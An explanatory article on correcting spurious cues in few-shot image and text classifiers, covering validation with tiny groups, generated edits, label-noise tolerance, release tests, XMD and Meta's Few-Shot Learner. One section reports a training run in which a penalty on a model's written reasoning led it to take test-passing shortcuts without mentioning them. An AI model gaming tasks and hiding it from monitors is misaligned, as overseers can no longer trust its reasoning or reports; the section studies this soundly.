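### Choosing a model with two validation images per group

Most corrections have settings that developers tune on validation data. If a minority group has two validation images, the result on one of them changes average group accuracy by 12.5 points.

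Suppose a weak model classifies about 30 percent of new images correctly in both minority groups, and a good model classifies about 80 percent correctly. The weak model's chance of getting all four minority validation images right is 0.3^4, or 0.8 percent, and the good model's is 0.8^4, or 41 percent. But Delzer and Bender searched about 150 combinations of settings for P-ClArC. If 150 weak models made independent errors, about one of them would get all four images right, while the good model would miss at least one image 59 percent of the time.

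The researchers found several such mistakes after checking the test data. For P-ClArC on the follicles, they chose a model that scored 76.6 percent on the test images, but changing only the formula for the concept direction would have given 81.1 percent. On the symmetric smile dataset with SpRAy labels, the RR-ClArC model they chose scored 57.0 percent. The model ranked twelfth on the validation data would have scored about 68.7 percent, the score of the model they chose with true labels.

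CFKD largely avoided this problem. Delzer and Bender kept its default settings and chose how long to fine-tune by feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts, which requires no real minority images. Some of CFKD's lead may therefore come from better model selection rather than a better correction. Group DRO was also less exposed to the problem, since Delzer and Bender had to tune only the strength of its penalty on large weights.

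### How far to trust the ranking

CFKD's teacher was an oracle network trained on equal numbers of images from every group. Delzer and Bender gave DFR no extra images because that would have been an unfair advantage, but CFKD benefited indirectly from the teacher's extra images. A human expert replacing the teacher would have had much more work than labelling the cue in 1,000 images, because the program generated four counterfactuals per image.

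Delzer and Bender's study isn't independent of CFKD, the method that performed best. Bender was the first author of the work that introduced CFKD, and both researchers co-wrote Bender and colleagues' 2025 study, which reported that CFKD outperformed the same four alternatives on largely the same datasets. The two studies therefore don't count as separate confirmations. However, Delzer and Bender searched for good settings much more thoroughly for the ClArC methods than for CFKD, and they reported CFKD's failure on tissue. But CFKD's default settings came from earlier work that included some of these datasets, which may have helped it.

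They also trained only one starting network per dataset, so the results don't show how much the scores would change with another training run. The 7-point difference for RR-ClArC on the squares suggests that smaller gaps are weak evidence that one method is better than another. By that standard, CFKD's lead over RR-ClArC is clear on the symmetric squares, the symmetric smiles and the asymmetric hair-color dataset, but not on the other six. Its lead over DFR is much more reliable, at 15 points on average.

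### Exact edits and generated edits

An independent comparison supports the idea that new examples work better than reweighting when a group is nearly empty. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 8,000 pictures with four added cues, including a color tint and a border. Each cue matched the label 95 percent of the time. On average, all four cues should mislead in only 8,000 × 0.05^4, or 0.05, training pictures, so that group was almost certainly empty.

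Worst-group accuracy was 0 percent without correction, 34.4 percent with Group DRO and 43.6 percent with DFR. Training on pictures in which a program had changed the cues at random raised it to 71.3 percent, close to the limit of about 73 percent for a network that used only the animals. But the edits were perfect, because the program had added the cues and could change them without altering the animal.

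Alavi also tested edits from an image generator, which a developer would need for ordinary photographs. These did much worse. The following table gives worst-group accuracy on standard benchmarks. In UrbanCars, the cues are the background and a second object. Spawrious contains pictures of dogs in misleading locations, and the table shows its two hardest versions:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Generated edits | Exact edits | Group DRO | DFR |
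|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 80.0% | 94.0% | 86.3% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 72.0% | 94.1% | 80.5% | 86.9% |
| Blond hair | 44.8% | 42.8% | – | 87.6% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | 73.2% | – | 80.1% | 71.9% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | 46.5% | – | 40.2% | 44.1% |

Generated edits beat both reweighting methods only in the last row. The generator rarely damaged the object but often failed to change the cue. Only 14 to 43 percent of the accepted edits switched the background to the other type. Newer image editors would probably do better.

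The number of blond men available for training helps explain why the hair-color results differ from those where CFKD did best, although both used pictures from the same collection. Delzer and Bender kept only 8, while the full collection has 1,387, which is plenty for reweighting. The generated edits failed because the networks never trained on pictures that broke the cue. In one of three runs, a quality check removed the edit that changed a person's gender, and in the other two it removed every edit.

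### Generated images and real ones in equal numbers

Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, compared generated and real images more directly. They grouped each class's training images by similarity, fine-tuned an image generator to produce more images like those in each group, and refitted a network's last layer on equal numbers of generated images from each group. They then repeated the refitting with the same groups and number of images, but used real training images.

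Worst-group accuracy was higher with generated images on all three tasks: 85.9 versus 80.8 percent on waterbirds, 79.5 versus 69.0 percent on hair color, and 73.4 versus 67.9 percent on cats and dogs. This fits the explanation that DFR did poorly in Delzer and Bender's study because a network learns little from images it has already seen in training.

Real images that the network hadn't seen were a stronger alternative to generated ones. On waterbirds, refitting the last layer on 133 held-out images from each true group gave 89.7 percent, more than any number of generated images that Luo and colleagues tried. On hair color, generated images did better than held-out ones (79.5 against 62.8 percent), but Luo and colleagues used a simplified form of DFR. The full version reaches 88.3 percent, compared with 85.7 percent for their complete method.

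Too few generated images can also make a model worse. On cats and dogs, worst-group accuracy was 64.2 percent without correction, 62.6 percent with 44 generated images, and 73.4 percent with 132. The smallest dataset that Luo and colleagues used to fine-tune the generator had 1,024 images, so their results don't show whether it could learn from a support set of 50.

### How many wrong labels a correction can tolerate

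Generated examples are useful only if their labels are right. Alavi measured the effect of wrong labels, using bird pictures with two cues, the background and a watermark. Replacing the backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5 to 93.4 percent. In another test, 5 percent of the edits also swapped the bird for one of the other class but kept the old label, as would happen if a teacher overlooked the change. Worst-group accuracy fell to 63.4 percent, lower than it was without the edits.

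A simplified model explains why such a small share matters. Suppose the bird itself always reveals the correct class, and a share δ of the training pictures shows the wrong bird for its label. The bird then favors the label by odds of (1 − δ) ÷ δ. To classify every group correctly, the model must give the bird more weight than the remaining cue and the imbalance between the classes combined:

(1 − δ) ÷ δ > [ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)] × [(1 − π) ÷ π],

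where ρ is how often the remaining cue matches the label and π is the smaller class's share of the data. In this test, the watermark matched the label 90 percent of the time and the smaller class made up 21 percent of the pictures. The right side is 9 × 3.76, or about 34, so the model tolerates errors in only about 3 percent of the pictures.

If the edits also cover the watermark, the first factor becomes 1 and the tolerance rises to 21 percent. If the classes were also equal in size, it would be 50 percent. A teacher's mistakes are therefore most harmful when the corrections leave another cue in place, which is likely if nobody has noticed that cue.

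Checking a small sample of edits can catch the worst problems. Alavi's program proposed swapping the birds along with legitimate edits. An audit found that all 50 sampled swaps were wrong, so that type of edit was excluded. Worst-group accuracy was 98.2 percent with the audit and 85.6 percent without it.

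## How can a developer check that the cue is gone before release?

The most direct check is to change the cue in new examples and see whether the corrected model's predictions change. Training can make an explanation look cleaner while the model goes on using the cue, so a cleaner explanation isn't proof. The check needs more examples than most support sets contain, about 96 per group for a margin of error of 10 percentage points.

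### How a penalty hid a model's shortcuts

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing a program that passes its tests but doesn't work.

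Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives results from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

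If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number of unmentioned shortcuts grew from about 11 to 46, while the number of mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) explains that written reasoning can omit what led to an answer even without such a penalty.

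### Why penalizing an attribution is different

Written reasoning is part of a model's output, so training can change the words without changing how the model solves the task. But a developer calculates an attribution from the network's response to an input. Training has to change that response to make a gradient smaller, so the model can't reduce the penalty just by leaving the cue out of its written reasoning.

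But a gradient covers only very small changes to the input. Suppose a horse classifier relies on a source tag whose visibility x runs from 0 (no tag) to 1 (fully visible), and the tag adds 3x to the log-odds of "horse". The gradient is 3 everywhere. Training with a penalty could replace this straight line with a steep step:

contribution of the tag = 3 ÷ (1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5))).

For a fully visible tag, the gradient is now about 0.003, so a gradient heatmap would hardly show the tag. But removing it still divides the odds of "horse" by about 20 (a drop of about 3 in log-odds), as much as before the correction.

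Something similar can happen in text classifiers. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) examined classifiers trained with a penalty meant to make their attributions resemble human rationales. When the attribution was attention in the network's top layer, classifiers could satisfy the penalty, but there was little evidence that they relied more on the words in the rationale.

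In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) measured explanations and behavior separately. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three cues: a colored square in the corner, a type of background matched to the class, or a color cast over the whole image. In the strongest version, the cue matched the class in 95 percent of training images. They then tested the networks on images with random cues.

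Penalizing attributions improved the agreement between explanations and the outlines of the clothes by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on copies that showed only the clothes raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. This worked best for the square and for strongly correlated backgrounds, and less well for the color cast, which is still visible on the clothes after the background is removed.

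### A release test in five steps

Since better explanations don't reliably bring better behavior, a release test should begin with behavior:

1. The developer makes versions of new examples with the cue removed, added and reversed, keeping the correct label the same.
2. They calculate accuracy for each class and each group.
3. They explain some predictions with a method that played no part in the correction.
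4. They search for other cues that the model may have started to use, and repeat the first two steps for any they find.
5. They compare the corrected model with one that received the same amount of human work in the form of ordinary labels.

For the film classifier, removing the cue means replacing *Soylent Green* with "this film", and adding it means inserting the title into reviews that don't mention it. Reversing the cue makes it point to the wrong class in every example, so only the negative reviews mention the title. Reversal is the hardest of the three tests, and it changed far more predictions than deletion did on Pezeshkpour and colleagues' film ratings. With photographs, a developer can often find suitable images instead of editing them, much as FewSTAB picks query images whose cues belong to other classes.

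If the developer can separate the cue from the object, they can also test each on its own. Dembinsky and colleagues subtract one accuracy from the other:

foreground preference = accuracy on objects alone − accuracy on cues alone.

Suppose a model with ten equally common classes correctly classifies 70 percent of objects shown alone and 40 percent of cues shown alone. It favors the object by 30 points but still uses the cue, because a model that ignored the cue would be correct on only 10 percent of the cues. The developer should therefore look at both accuracies as well as the difference.

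A successful correction may lower accuracy on ordinary test data, where the cue still helps. Dembinsky and colleagues often saw this drop when accuracy on images with random cues improved. The developer should decide before the test how large a drop is acceptable, to avoid the temptation to choose whichever figure looks better.

Accuracy by group shows whether the model still makes the old mistake, and can also reveal an overcorrection. If the title now counts against a film, accuracy will be low on positive reviews that mention the title. For text, a line of code that detects the cue can sort the examples into groups. Ravuru and Srivastava used groups made this way to refit the last layer of a classifier for toxic comments. Its worst-group accuracy was 70.1 percent, the same as with groups based on human labels.

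The explanation method in the third step should work differently from the one used in the correction. After Friedrich and colleagues penalized gradients, the gradients no longer highlighted the cue, but another explanation method still did. A developer who has penalized gradients could use counterfactual explanations instead. In the watermarked portraits, for example, the correction hasn't fully worked if the smallest change that turns "not smiling" into "smiling" is still a bolder watermark.

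### Finding a replacement cue

A model can pass every test for the old cue because it has switched to another one. To look for this, the developer can compare the average contribution of each word to "positive" before and after the correction. The results might look like this:

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Soylent | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| Fleischer | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| enjoyed | +0.9 | +1.0 |

Richard Fleischer directed *Soylent Green*, so a review that mentions the title may also mention him. The correction removed the title's influence, but the director's name now affects the predictions almost as much as the title did. Tests that edit only the title wouldn't reveal this if the name stayed in the review or never appeared in the test set. The developer would need to insert the name into other reviews and see whether the predictions change.

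The search should cover both the words that rank highest after the correction and the words whose contribution grew. A replacement cue may have ranked low before the correction, so a person who looked only at the top words then would have missed it. Cues that aren't single words, such as length or writing style, need separate tests.

### Comparing the loop with ordinary labelling

The fifth step shows whether the explanations were worth the time they took. The developer spends as long assigning labels as the marking and checking took, trains a second model on those labels, and tests both models on the same data. Both models should also get the same number of training runs and attempts at finding good settings.

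Because the test examples are the same, the useful ones are those that only one model gets right. Suppose there are 100 examples, of which 14 are right only with the corrected model and 6 only with the model that received more labels. The corrected model is ahead by 8 points. The standard error of this difference is

√(14 + 6 − (14 − 6)² ÷ 100) ÷ 100 ≈ 0.044,

or 4.4 points. The lead is less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance. With 400 examples and the same proportions, the standard error would be 2.2 points and the lead would be convincing for these two trained models. The developer would still need several training runs to know whether the loop itself is better, since another run could give different models.

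### How many examples each group needs

With two examples in a group, measured accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. A model that is right half the time has a 25 percent chance of a perfect score. For larger groups, the usual formula for a 95 percent margin of error is

m = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n),

where p is the model's accuracy on the group and n is the number of examples. Solving for n gives

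n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m².

If accuracy is near 50 percent and the margin is 10 points, n is 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 96. Other cases come to:

| Accuracy | Examples for a margin of 10 points | Examples for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96 | 384 |
| 80% | 61 | 246 |
| 90% | 35 | 138 |

The developer doesn't know the accuracy in advance, so 96 is the safe choice for a 10-point margin. The formula is unreliable when accuracy is close to 0 or 100 percent, because it gives a margin of zero for a perfect score. If a model makes no errors on n examples, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. The error rate could therefore be almost 10 percent after a perfect score on 30 examples, or about 3 percent after a perfect score on 96.

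Two classes and a cue that is either present or absent make four groups, so the test needs about 384 examples, or 96 per group. That is nearly eight times the size of a support set of 50. If a minority group makes up 1 percent of the data, the developer would have to check about 9,600 randomly sampled examples to find 96 from that group.

Editing lets the developer fill all four groups from only 192 labelled reviews, 96 positive and 96 negative, by making one version of each with the title and one without. The two versions of a review aren't independent, but each group still contains 96 different reviews. The developer should include some real counterexamples where possible, because edited text or images may contain traces of the editing that don't occur in real data.

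Measured worst-group accuracy tends to be too low because it is the lowest of several uncertain estimates. If a model is right 80 percent of the time in each of four groups, and each group is tested on 96 independent examples, the standard error for each group is about 4 points and the lowest measured accuracy will be about 76 percent on average. The developer should report every group's size and margin of error along with the worst result.

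### Why the test examples must stay out of the correction

If the developer trains on the test examples, the model can memorize their labels and pass the test while still relying on the cue elsewhere. Using them only to choose settings or decide when to stop training also makes the test unreliable. For example, if 20 corrected models are each right 70 percent of the time in a group of 96 examples, and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 79 percent on average, although it is no better than the others. Selection is much less reliable with only two validation images in a group, as in Delzer and Bender's comparison.

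Even careful studies sometimes choose settings on test data. Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by accuracy on images with random cues, then reported the improvement on those same images. This makes the improvements look somewhat larger than they would on fresh images. It also makes the gains from attribution penalties less impressive, since they were small even with this advantage.

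A developer should keep two sets of examples apart from the support set, using one to read explanations, choose settings and decide whether another round of correction is needed, and saving the other for the final test. All versions of a review should go in the same set, because otherwise the model could train on one version and recognize another during testing. If the correction used "Gang Orange" as a replacement title, the final test should use titles that the model hasn't seen in training.

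If the model fails the final test and the developer uses the failures to plan another correction, those examples become part of the correction and the next final test needs new ones. It can help to set aside extra test examples at the outset. A test set from another source is also useful. Ravuru and Srivastava refitted classifiers on groups that their program had constructed, then tested them on HANS, the word-overlap test set, which other researchers had built. Accuracy on HANS rose by up to 12.6 points.

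### XMD, a tool for correcting text classifiers

Developers don't have to build the correction part of the loop themselves. Lee, Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *XMD*, present an open-source program with a web page on which people can inspect and correct a text classifier. It works as follows:

1. The developer supplies a trained classifier and its training data.
2. XMD uses gradients to calculate how much each word contributed to each prediction.
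3. It shows these scores for one text at a time, or averages them to rank words across the whole dataset.
4. The user clicks on a word to reduce or increase its importance, either in one text or in every text that contains it.
5. XMD retrains the classifier, which the developer can then download and put to use.

In one example, a classifier treats the word "muslims" as a sign of hate speech, even in a sentence that distinguishes Muslims from terrorists. A user can remove the word's importance across the whole dataset. Retraining then minimizes

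L = L_task + L_ER,

where L_task is the usual error on the labels and L_ER is the distance between the word scores and the user's targets. The target is 0 for a word the user removes and 1 for a word the user adds. If "muslims" has a score of 0.75 and a target of 0, its squared error is about 0.56. XMD can use either squared or absolute errors.

Lee and colleagues tested corrections to single texts on a sentiment classifier trained on short sentences from film reviews. They simulated the user's clicks with rationales that annotators had already marked. Accuracy was:

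| Test data | No correction | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences, same source | 93.4% | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 89.1% | 88.4% | 92.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 89.0% | 91.8% | 94.4% |
| Full film reviews | 82.0% | 94.5% | 94.0% |

Lee and colleagues summarize the improvement as up to 18 percent, but the largest gain in these results is 12.5 percentage points, or about 15 percent of the starting accuracy.

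Corrections to whole words worked less consistently. For a hate-speech classifier, the simulated user removed words for groups of people, such as "black" and "muslims". Lee and colleagues tried six versions of the correction on three datasets from other sources. Accuracy rose in 10 of the 18 cases and fell in 8. On one dataset of social media posts, accuracy ranged from 59.3 to 67.9 percent, compared with 64.5 percent without correction. Without another test, a developer could easily have released a classifier that the correction had made worse.

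Two graduate students also timed the work on 50 texts. Marking words took about 60 seconds per text in XMD, where they could start from the classifier's explanation, and about 110 seconds without it. The saving is useful to someone who already wants rationales. The fifth step of the release test needs a different comparison, because both methods involve marking words and the timings don't show what the same time spent on ordinary labels would achieve.

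XMD corrects a classifier by penalizing its attributions, so the warning from Dembinsky and colleagues applies. A better-looking word list after retraining may only show that training reached the user's targets. The developer still has to edit the words in new texts and measure accuracy by group.

### Meta's Few-Shot Learner

Few-shot models have been making decisions in large products for years. Meta's *Harmful content can evolve quickly* (2021) describes Few-Shot Learner, a system the company had recently deployed on Facebook and Instagram to find posts that break its rules. Meta had usually needed months to collect and label thousands or millions of examples of a new type of harmful content, but with the new system it could respond within weeks.

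The system first learned from billions of general language examples, then from posts that Meta had labelled over the years, and finally from short texts explaining a new policy. It can work from a policy description alone, from a description with fewer than 50 examples, or after fine-tuning on a few examples. Meta turned each label into a sentence, such as "This is hate speech", and trained the model to decide whether that sentence follows from the post.

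Utama and colleagues found that few-shot fine-tuning made RoBERTa rely on word overlap in this kind of task. A similar cue could lead a moderation system to mistake a news report about hate speech for hate speech, because the report and the label sentence both contain that phrase. Meta gives no evidence that its system made this mistake, but adding and removing the phrase would be a simple test for it.

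One of Meta's own tests covered posts that discourage vaccination, such as "Vaccine or DNA changer?". Meta ran offline tests and also compared results on its platforms with and without the system. It reports that the system helped reduce prevalence, the share of all views that go to harmful posts.

Prevalence is a sensible measure of how much harm remains, but a poor test for spurious cues. Suppose 50 of 10,000 views go to harmful posts, a prevalence of 0.5 percent. A system that relies too much on the word "DNA" removes 30 of these views, along with 200 views of harmless posts about genetics. Only 20 of the remaining 9,770 views go to harmful posts, so prevalence falls to 0.2 percent even though most of the removals were mistakes. A developer could detect the problem by measuring accuracy on harmless posts that mention DNA.

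Meta's short public article doesn't mention explanations of predictions or tests for particular cues, though the company may have done such tests without describing them. Since 2021, general-purpose language models have made the same approach available to almost any developer, who can put a policy and a few labelled posts in a prompt. Some companies now publish much longer safety reports on these models. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, for instance, includes an assessment of cheating and of gaming the task specification, but this checks a general-purpose model and isn't a correction loop for a classifier with its own support set.

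Neither Meta nor Lee and colleagues document a developer who explained a few-shot model's predictions, had someone judge them, corrected the model and retested it before release. The correction studies in the earlier sections were also experiments, not product launches. They give developers good reasons to run a release test, but they don't show how often this full process has stopped a faulty few-shot model from reaching users.
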